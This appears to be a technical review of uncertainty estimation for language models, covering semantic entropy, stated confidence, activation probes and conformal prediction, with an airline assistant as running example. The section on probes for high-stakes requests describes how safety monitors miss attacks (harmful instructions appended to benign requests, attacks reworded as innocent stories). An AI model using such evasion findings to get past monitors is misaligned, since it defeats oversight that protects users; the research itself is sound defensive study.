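A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its N tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(t_N)

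One method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token in its answer, and a lower product means a higher uncertainty score. Longer answers tend to score as more uncertain just because they are longer, since five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59 and twenty give 0.12. A common remedy is to use the average log-probability per token, which is the same for both answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. A variant of the method uses the entropy over all possible tokens at each position instead of the probability of the chosen one.

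Low token probability can also reflect freedom of wording rather than doubt about the facts. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) describes this problem for translation, where several synonyms or sentence structures may all be right. The valid options share the probability, so each gets a modest amount even if the model has no doubt about the meaning. The airline's assistant could be certain of the cabin baggage limit and still split its probability between "8 kg" and "eight kilos".

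Training on human preferences distorts the probabilities too, because it concentrates them on whatever earned the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues tested a preference-trained model that looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three evaluations. Such rescaling does little to improve the ranking of cases by confidence, as Rabanser and Papernot found when they recalibrated image classifiers.

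### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues deal with the wording problem by measuring the spread of meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group answers that entail each other. In the context of a question about the baggage limit, "8 kg" and "The limit is eight kilos" each imply the other, so they share a group. "There is a limit" follows from "8 kg" but not the other way round, so it goes in a different group.
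3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where P(C) is the probability of group C:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × log₂ P(C)

P(C) can be the summed probability of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the values for all groups add up to 1. The discrete version uses the group's share of the samples, so it needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well.

Suppose the assistant answers "How heavy may my cabin bag be?" ten times, in ten different wordings.

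| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × log₂(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 10 kg | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. Another customer asks where to drop off a pushchair, and the ten answers again have ten different wordings, but all of them mean "at the gate", so the semantic entropy is 0. If the airline counted exact wordings instead of meanings, both questions would score log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the airline couldn't use the score to decide which one to flag.

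Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other signals on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple mathematics. They used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, so the grouping made a large difference. These models are old, but semantic entropy's scores were stable across families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81.

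The grouping step relies on a second model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) to compare the meanings of answers, and it can be too strict. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and flagged the question, even though Llama 2 had answered it correctly. Long answers need more steps. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the resulting entropies.

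Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It gives a low score to a misconception that the model repeats every time.

For answers that are already short and fixed in form, the grouping model may be unnecessary. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) took five samples per prompt from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the final number or option letter from each, and computed the entropy of those answers. AUROCs for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.64 with GPT-4o to 0.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores closely matched those of semantic entropy, which was almost guaranteed because the paper implemented semantic entropy by exact matching, without a language model to compare meanings. Results were far better for following formatting instructions (0.963)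 than for school mathematics (0.680) or multiple choice (0.656). The formatting result is less useful than it looks, because the "answer" compared across samples was the verdict of an automatic compliance check, and a system that can run the check can simply reject the outputs that fail it.

Small samples also limit how finely an airline can set its review rate. Five answers can split in only seven ways (all the same, four against one, and so on), which allows at most seven different scores. In the study by Arana and colleagues, the scores of correct answers were heavily concentrated at zero. If 15% of the day's questions score above zero and the airline has staff to review 25%, it can't use the score to choose the other 10%.

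A busy service would need a lot of compute to sample ten answers to every question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy directly from the model's activations. Repeated sampling is then needed only to collect training data, and the classifier can be trained without knowing which answers were right.

### Stated confidence

Kadavath and colleagues call one variant of stated confidence P(True). The model first answers the question. It then gets a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) for true and (B) for false. The score is the probability that the model gives to (A), rather than a number that it writes.

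In their tests, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and was usually close to 50%. Twenty examples with known outcomes made it reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement on short-answer tasks, though less on long ones. When P(True) was above 50%, the largest model's answers were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of only 0.698 for P(True), well behind semantic entropy, but it improved with model size and they thought it might become more competitive with very capable models.

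An even simpler method is to prompt for a percentage, which works with any model that produces text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used 200 multiple-choice questions that invite overconfidence, about details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Answers were scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% every time gets 0.1875.

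Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

When setting a threshold, the distribution of stated percentages matters as much as the average. Given the same prompt as Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of percentages and was right more often when it stated a higher one. Flash-Lite's percentages were a crude and misleading score, and nearly all of them were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Any threshold between those two clusters sends about the same share of answers to review, which leaves little room to choose a different review rate. The test had only 200 questions, all by one author, so the ranking of the models is less informative than the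 size of the gap between them.

Words such as "likely" are harder to interpret than percentages. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 such expressions, from an average of 336 human ratings each. They used this table to score the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores had some predictive value in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. A word like "possible" often signals much less uncertainty when these models use it than when people do. Duan and colleagues therefore fitted a separate table for each model, choosing the numbers that best explained which answers were right. With these tables, a single answer gave about as good an uncertainty score as methods that need many samples, but fitting the tables requires a set of labelled answers.

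Training can also improve a model's stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a training method that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. The method cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated 36% confidence would also have a very low calibration error, but its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so its stated confidence must have separated right from wrong answers to some extent.

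According to the paper, the pretrained model already contained the information, and training improved how the model expressed it in words. This supports the case for single-model signals. Marashian and colleagues studied translation using two open models without such training. Stated confidence was about as good as token probability at finding errors, but neither was good, and the two had little to no correlation.

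### Probes

Inside a language model, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns one such list into a score:

score = σ(w · (a − μ)/s + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one chosen layer, usually for the last token of the prompt or averaged over all tokens. Subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the spread s puts the activations on a common scale. The weights w and the offset b come from logistic regression on labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the language model, which already computes the activations when it runs, so each score adds only a few thousand multiplications. Developers normally train probes at several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples.

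A probe's training labels determine what it measures. A probe trained on right and wrong answers scores the risk of error, while one trained on harmless and dangerous requests scores how dangerous a request is. The second score isn't a measure of uncertainty, even if it has the same threshold and goes to the same reviewer.

Simple probes have not been especially good at spotting wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the final activations with 400 examples per dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the average token probability on 500 trivia questions and seven models. Token probability did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.752, against 0.671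 for the probe. A few hundred questions is not much data for fitting thousands of weights, so better-trained probes might match token probability. Probes also have the advantage, which AUROC doesn't measure, that they can flag a question before the model starts answering, though for Qwen2.5-7B the probe's AUROC at that point was only 0.63.

More training data helps mainly when it resembles the questions the system will face. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor on trivia, adjusting the whole model rather than fitting a linear probe. It still reached 0.928 on simple arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing passages of fiction. Adding those tasks to the training data raised the last two figures to 0.881 and 0.853.

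### Probes for high-stakes requests

The strongest results for probes come from a different target, the stakes of an interaction. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise interactions that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice or a complaint about dangerous negligence on a building site. Even a heated argument about where to have dinner counts as low-stakes.

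All the training data were synthetic. GPT-4o generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. It also rated every message for stakes and for its own confidence in the rating. McKenzie and colleagues removed the doubtful messages and those whose stakes could be guessed from single words such as "minor". The probes used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Most experiments used an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one.

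They tested the probes on six existing datasets with about 6,500 examples in total: conversations with an AI assistant, tool-using dialogues, two sets of medical texts, mental health posts and deliberately provocative prompts. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, although most of these texts were written by people and looked quite unlike the training data. The probes did about as well as separate language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Monitors with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better.

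GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and McKenzie and colleagues again discarded ambiguous cases. The AUROC therefore measures performance on fairly clear examples and, in part, agreement with GPT-4o. However, McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that people largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes messages, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half of the test messages were high-stakes, unlike the messages an airline would receive. If 10 of an airline's 1,000 daily requests were high-stakes, the probe would catch about four of them and miss the other six, and it would also flag about ten harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor most of the other monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects users.

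The researchers propose using the probe as a first filter instead. The probe scores every interaction. The system sends those with middling scores to a language-model monitor and averages the two results. This worked better than either method alone, except with the most expensive monitor. However, messages with confidently low scores never reach the second monitor, and some dangerous messages score low. The probe gave instructions for harassing people a lower score when those instructions followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Conversely, it classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

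Google has since put probes into its user-facing Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. A plain linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks inside very long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal. A 100-token request among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code makes up one nine-thousandth of the average. The selected probe instead averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest result, which cut the misses on long prompts to 3% without any long prompts in training.

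This probe had an error of 2.64% on a measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% when it judged every prompt, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much. When the probe decided the clear cases and Gemini Flash decided the 8% in between, the error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide. When another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The deployment shows that probes are cheap and accurate enough for a first pass over real traffic, at least for a well-defined harm with labelled examples.

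### Detecting a state and predicting an outcome

An assistant that works in several steps builds on its own earlier output, so one wrong intermediate result can spoil everything after it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied whether a single model's signals can catch this. They used a program to generate 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. The program also made versions in which an earlier step already contained a wrong result, for 1,400 traces in all. Some of the planted results were off by one or ten times too large. Others came from a wrong operation, a wrong unit or a wrong percentage. Goel and colleagues trained linear probes to tell corrupted traces from clean ones in five variants of small models, then tested whether the same probes could predict failures. The AUROCs were:

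| Model variant | Probe, detecting the planted error | Best token-level signal, detecting the planted error | Probe, predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

Detection still worked when all versions of a problem stayed out of the training data, and a probe trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91. It therefore did not depend on memorising problems or recognising only one kind of error.

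A probe can detect planted errors almost perfectly and still predict failure no better than chance. The detection column compares corrupted traces with clean ones, while the failure column compares corrupted traces in which the planted error turned a right final answer into a wrong one with the other corrupted traces. Every trace in the failure comparison contains a planted error, so a perfect detector would give them all high scores, and those scores would barely help to rank them by whether they failed.

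A model may carry a trace of the wrong number in its activations and still recalculate from the original figures, so a probe that detects the trace doesn't show whether the model will use the number. Similarly, an airline's check could spot every misspelt passenger name without showing which passengers will be turned away, because that depends on whether anyone at the gate compares the name with the passport.

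Removing the detected state did not reliably correct the answer either. In one remedy that Goel and colleagues tried, the model redid the previous step whenever the probe flagged a step. The probe then fired on 32–39% of corrupted traces instead of 96–100%, but across 65 traces with Qwen2.5-3B, redoing the step corrected 21 wrong answers and made 16 right ones wrong. Roy and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction that their probe had identified, in seven models and at six strengths, and corrected no wrong answers. Both results suggest that a probe can detect something that accompanies an error without causing the wrong answer, although a different intervention might have worked.

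The near-chance figures for failure measure only how well the probe predicts which planted errors turn a right answer into a wrong one. Goel and colleagues count a trace as a failure if the model gets the problem right without the planted error and wrong with it. The standard models solved just 23–31% of the clean problems, so most traces could not count as failures, and many of the "non-failures" also ended in wrong answers. They also trained the probe on whether a trace contained a planted error, not on whether the final answer was wrong, so a probe trained on outcomes might predict them better.

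It is also unclear how well these results apply to an assistant in ordinary use. A program planted the errors, and a model's own mistakes may leave weaker signals. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and models that struggle with short arithmetic problems are a poor guide to current systems. Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode did especially badly, solving 12.8% of the clean problems and 1.2% of the corrupted ones. Its outputs on corrupted problems averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning mode, so the set-up may have prevented it from working properly.

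The "saying" half of the title refers to stated confidence. When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always gave the lowest or highest value, and answers rated lowest were wrong about as often as those rated highest. When not asked, none of the four standard variants hedged in any of its 258 traces. Small models may be particularly prone to giving extreme ratings, since Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

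A gap between activations and written output also appears in computer security. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) used pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one with the vulnerability fixed. On types of weakness absent from the probe's training data, a probe scored the vulnerable function higher in 61–67% of pairs. The model's written verdicts were right about both functions in only 1–13% of pairs, because it nearly always gave the two the same verdict. These percentages exaggerate the difference, since random guessing would get 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second. The probe's advantage was also narrow, and not always statistically significant, when the model could reason first and was judged on the probabilities behind its verdict instead of the verdict itself. Token probabilities therefore provided much of the information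 missing from the written answer, without a probe.

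## Setting thresholds with a guarantee: conformal prediction

None of the scores described so far has a known error rate. The airline can set its threshold at 0.3 because that worked on last month's questions, but a semantic entropy of 1.3 bits doesn't translate into a share of wrong answers, and a stated confidence of 80% means different things from different models. Advocates of conformal prediction therefore trust no raw score by itself. They accept any score, good or bad, and choose the threshold with a procedure that limits how often the system leaves out the right answer. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look up documents, criticises entropy in particular because it stays the same when two answers swap probabilities, even though the model may have gone from right to wrong.

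### From calibration cases to a set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and N calibration cases, which have known answers and were not in the training data. Suppose the airline's assistant chooses among three actions for each request, and staff have recorded the right action for 99 past requests. The airline accepts an error rate ε of 0.1, so it wants the conformal set to contain the right action at least 90% of the time.

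1. Compute a nonconformity score for the right action in each calibration case. The score is higher when an answer fits the model's output less well. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the action.
2. Sort the N scores and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold q̂ is the 90th smallest score. Papers usually call it the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N quantile. Suppose it is 0.70.
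3. For a new request, score every possible action and keep those that score at most q̂. In this case, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.30.

The procedure guarantees that

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new request comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than q̂, so the set contains the right action. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated, but a bad model leads to a looser threshold and larger sets.

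The guarantee formally requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. There must also be enough calibration cases. With eight cases and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the method has to keep every option.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the prediction set to decide which cases to flag. If the set has exactly one option, the system acts on it. If it has several, the system escalates the case and shows the reviewer those options. An empty set triggers a full manual review.

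### Two requests that change places

Suppose the assistant now receives two requests and assigns these probabilities to its three possible actions:

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 |
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 1.19 bits | 1.44 bits |
| Options with at least 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Result | Escalate | Proceed |

B is the less certain request by both top probability and entropy, so an airline that could review only one of them would choose B. The conformal rule instead escalates A and lets B proceed.

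Wang, Xie and colleagues state that, in general, the set has one member when the top probability reaches the threshold and the second-highest doesn't. With three options, the top probability is at least a third, so at a threshold of 0.30 the flag depends only on the second-highest. At thresholds above 0.5, two options can't both reach the threshold, so the rule is just a threshold on the top probability.

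If the model's probabilities are accurate, its top choice is wrong 40% of the time for requests like A and 45% for requests like B. The rule therefore escalates the request that the assistant is more likely to get right. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers how often the sets contain the right action, averaged over all such requests. A's set contains it 95% of the time and B's only 55%.

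Using a different score can reverse which request gets escalated. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) rank the options and score each by the total probability of that option and those above it (the full version also adds some randomness). Suppose calibration sets the threshold at 0.85, so options scoring above that are dropped. The scores for A are 0.60, 0.95 and 1, so only the top option remains and the assistant proceeds. For B they are 0.55, 0.80 and 1, so two options remain and the assistant escalates. Both rules have the same 90% guarantee, but they send opposite requests to the reviewer.

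### What a better score buys

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, notes that any score function produces valid sets, but that their size and usefulness depend heavily on which function is used. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) gives an example from ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, with a coverage target of 80%. Replacing a score based on the maximum probability with one that used the full distribution cut the average set from 125 options to 40.

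*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on a language model, Qwen3-8B, using questions with six options and a coverage target of 90%. In a test of document summarisation, a score based on the model's raw probabilities left 2.52 options on average and covered the right one 89% of the time. The paper's own score, which comes from a probe on the model's activations and is averaged over several paraphrases of the question, left 1.00 on average and covered the right one 95% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled questions and chose the right summary 94% of the time, against 60% for the raw probabilities. Much of the apparent improvement in uncertainty estimation is therefore due to more accurate classification.

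A conformal set also misses any uncertainty that its score misses. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) points out that sets built on a single network's softmax probabilities can't capture epistemic uncertainty. If the assistant learned only the dog rule, the set for the rabbit request probably contains only "no". Calibration can loosen the threshold for all requests, but it can't identify this one as unusual for the airline.

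Set size is also a coarse measure, because a set drawn from three options can have only four sizes, including zero. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes set size as a snapshot at one chosen error level and treats the coverage guarantee and the amount of uncertainty in a set as separate questions.

If the airline fixes the error rate, it can't also fix the review rate. If staff can read 100 requests a day and the calibrated sets lead to 300 escalations, the airline needs a better score, more staff or a higher ε.

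### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early application of conformal prediction to language models. The researchers gave a robot instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter held a metal bowl and a plastic one. Google's PaLM 2-L model proposed four next steps, and the system added a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigned a probability to the letter labelling each option. The researchers calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios, and the robot asked a person whenever more than one option passed it.

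One experiment compared five ways of triggering help in a simulation where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were ambiguous about objects, numbers or positions, and the target success rate was 85%.

| Trigger | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Keeps options above the calibrated threshold | Closest to the target overall |
| Cumulative probability | Adds options from the top until their total probability reaches the target | Did not hold the target consistently |
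| Prompt ensemble | Uses the same rule, but with each option's share of the model's choices across 20 prompts | Good at looser targets, but 20 times the computation |
| Prompted set | The model writes the set itself | Worst of the five |
| Prompted yes/no | The model writes "certain" or "uncertain" | Good at some success rates, but not adjustable |

In some scenarios, the model never chose the right option under any of the 20 prompts, so the ensemble gave that option zero probability. Asking for more help then stopped improving the results. The comparison doesn't show that ensemble scores are worse than token probabilities, because Ren and colleagues applied conformal calibration only to the token probabilities. They suggest combining ensembles with conformal prediction in future work.

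A test on a real robot arm that sorted toy food compared only the conformal and cumulative rules, using the same probabilities for both. The cumulative rule was tuned so that both reached a plan success rate of 76%. The conformal rule asked for help on 58% of steps, against 72% for the cumulative rule. This saving is useful, but the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials. Without any help, plan success was only 41%.

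When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, the new model was biased towards the last two answer letters. Its plans still succeeded 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. This illustrates the advocates' argument, since a poor score led to more human effort but did not push the success rate below the target.

A task with several steps complicates the guarantee, because each action changes what the robot sees next. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the steps are independent, all ten steps of a task will be right only about 60% of the time. Calibrating each step separately doesn't calibrate the whole task, a problem that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also raises for software agents. Ren and colleagues instead treat the whole sequence as one calibration case and score it by the lowest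 confidence the model gave to any correct step, so that one threshold covers the entire task. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text description of the scene is accurate, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the approach to teams of robots. Treating the team as one large robot makes the number of joint actions grow exponentially with the number of robots, so they have the robots choose in turn. Each robot has its own prediction set, so a user can see which one is unsure.

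### Agents that agree on a wrong answer

More recent work applies conformal sets to groups of language models. Wang, Xie and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B spend four rounds debating questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark with ten options per question. The models stated a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these and calibrated the result.

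By the last round, the three models had agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 test questions. With a 95% coverage target, the system would have escalated 81.9% of these because their conformal sets held more than one option. It would also have escalated 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer.

A simple rule that escalated whenever the top averaged probability was below 0.95 did almost as well as the conformal rule. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal rule caught about 15 more errors but led to about 175 more unnecessary reviews. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that simple thresholds are competitive, but argue that their method has the advantage of providing a guarantee and a list of remaining options.

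Results varied greatly by subject. In law, the rule flagged 97.5% of wrong agreements but also 95.9% of right ones, so it hardly separated them. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the 35 wrong agreements. Coverage was close to 95% in both subjects, so it is a poor measure of flag quality.

Better evidence supports the value of the list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. They classified briefly shown photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or names in sentences. Some got no help, some saw the model's top three options, and some saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three. People with conformal sets were more accurate than those with three options on all three tasks (59.1% against 55.4% on the emotion task, for example). However, they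 were not consistently faster, and on two of the tasks the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people who had the model's help.

An assistant that writes free text has no fixed list of options. One approach, ConU, samples several answers and scores each by how often its meaning recurs and how well it agrees with the others. The resulting set can only contain sampled answers, so if the model never generates the right one, no threshold can add it. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this the generated-support limitation. Ren and colleagues' extra option for anything not listed is a partial remedy, because it lets the system escalate when all its proposals are wrong.

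Other methods calibrate the decision to answer. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses conformal calibration on a modified semantic entropy score to decide whether the model should answer or abstain. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control the error rate among the answers the system gives. For an airline that sends customers one answer, controlling this error rate is more useful than a guarantee about sets. In the example above, the method would directly count the 45% of errors on requests like B.

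### What the average hides

A 90% coverage guarantee can hold overall while coverage is much lower for some groups of cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) aimed for 90% coverage on clinical questions from six common medical specialties. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% overall, but 86.2% on infectious diseases and 92.4% on cardiology. With 145 questions per specialty, chance could explain that gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result from Llama-3.1-70B, which covered only 85.5% of all 870 questions. Testoni and Calixto attribute that shortfall to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration data. DeepSeek-R1-70B exceeded the target, at 93.8%.

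One response is to set a separate threshold for each group. Boman describes a version that calibrates each class of answer separately, and Xin and colleagues test one that clusters questions by meaning and adjusts the threshold for each cluster. Finer groups each have fewer calibration cases, and the prediction sets tend to grow. On general-knowledge questions, sets based on Qwen3-8B's raw probabilities grew from 2.18 to 3.58 options when the threshold could vary, while sets based on Xin and colleagues' own score grew only from 2.05 to 2.29. No grouping gives an exact guarantee for an individual customer, and Boman says it isn't possible to give the probability that any specific set contains the right answer.

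The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the airline might have drawn. Once the airline has drawn one set, its actual coverage is fixed but unknown. Boman shows that this coverage follows a beta distribution across draws. With 99 cases and a 90% target, it falls between about 83% and 95% in 19 of 20 draws. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 88–92%. Ren and colleagues dealt with this variation by calibrating to a stricter target, so that 400 scenarios would be enough to reach the intended success rate in 99% of draws.

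### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee no longer applies if new requests come from a different source than the calibration cases. Even rewording the questions can lower coverage. Xin and colleagues calibrated on original questions and tested on versions that a language model had reworded. With a score that averages Qwen3-8B's raw probabilities over paraphrases, coverage of general-knowledge questions fell from 90.4% to 84.8%. With their own score, coverage stayed above 90%.

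If the mix of requests has changed but the right answer to each request has not, the airline can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new requests. Suppose 80% of its calibration cases are in English and 20% in Spanish, but new routes make the split even. Each English case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each Spanish case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the threshold becomes a quantile of the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right. Reweighting doesn't help if the airline has changed its pet policy, because the recorded answers are out of date.

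Nobody knows the exact weights for free-form prompts, which differ in far more ways than language. The right answer for the new case is also unknown, so the method treats that case's score as infinitely high and includes it with its own weight. If that weight exceeds a share ε of the total, the set has to contain every option, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the set useless.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They convert prompts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. The classifier's output determines the weights. They then replace the new case's weight with a constant, by default the largest weight in the calibration data. The method needs a batch of new prompts but not their answers. Lin and colleagues report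 more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, when calibration and test subjects differed.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of subgroups, also using a classifier to estimate which group a case belongs to. In detecting a language model's false statements, both this method and standard conformal prediction came close to the target on average, but the standard method's results varied more across mixes.

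For gradual drift, the airline can reduce the weight of older cases. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) suggests weights that shrink by a constant factor with age and proves a limit on how much drift can reduce coverage. The limit depends on how different the old and new cases are, and Lin and colleagues point out that this difference can't be estimated in practice without the new answers. Discounting also lowers the effective sample size, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that this makes coverage more variable. If each case gets 1% less weight than the next newer one, even an endless record is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted cases.

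Online methods adjust the threshold as answers come in. With a 10% error target, the airline could raise q̂ by 0.045 whenever a set misses the right action and lower it by 0.005 whenever a set contains it. One increase cancels nine decreases, so the long-run error rate settles at 10% even if the requests keep changing. But the airline has to find out the right action for every request, including those the assistant handled alone, and errors can still cluster just after a sudden change. Conformal escalation that learns from reviewers gets less feedback, since reviewers only see the cases sent to them.

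### Coverage and harm

When a fraudster tells an assistant to cancel three hundred strangers' flights, the prediction set may contain only "cancel the bookings". If the calibration labels record what the user asked for, that set counts as correct and the assistant proceeds.

The guarantee applies to whatever the labels record, so staff could label the right action for a harmful request as "refuse", and a set that left out refusal would then count as a miss. This helps, but harmful requests are rare and the guarantee treats all misses alike. A 95% target allows 50 misses among the airline's 1,000 daily requests, so the sets could leave out the right action for all 40 harmful ones and still meet the target. A separate threshold for harmful requests would need enough labelled examples of them, and fraudsters who change their methods once the assistant starts refusing would break exchangeability.

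## Do different estimators flag the same inputs?

Conformal calibration controls how often the airline's sets contain the right action, but the underlying score determines which requests go to staff. If Monte Carlo dropout, semantic entropy and a probe would flag roughly the same hundred requests, the airline can use whichever needs the least compute.

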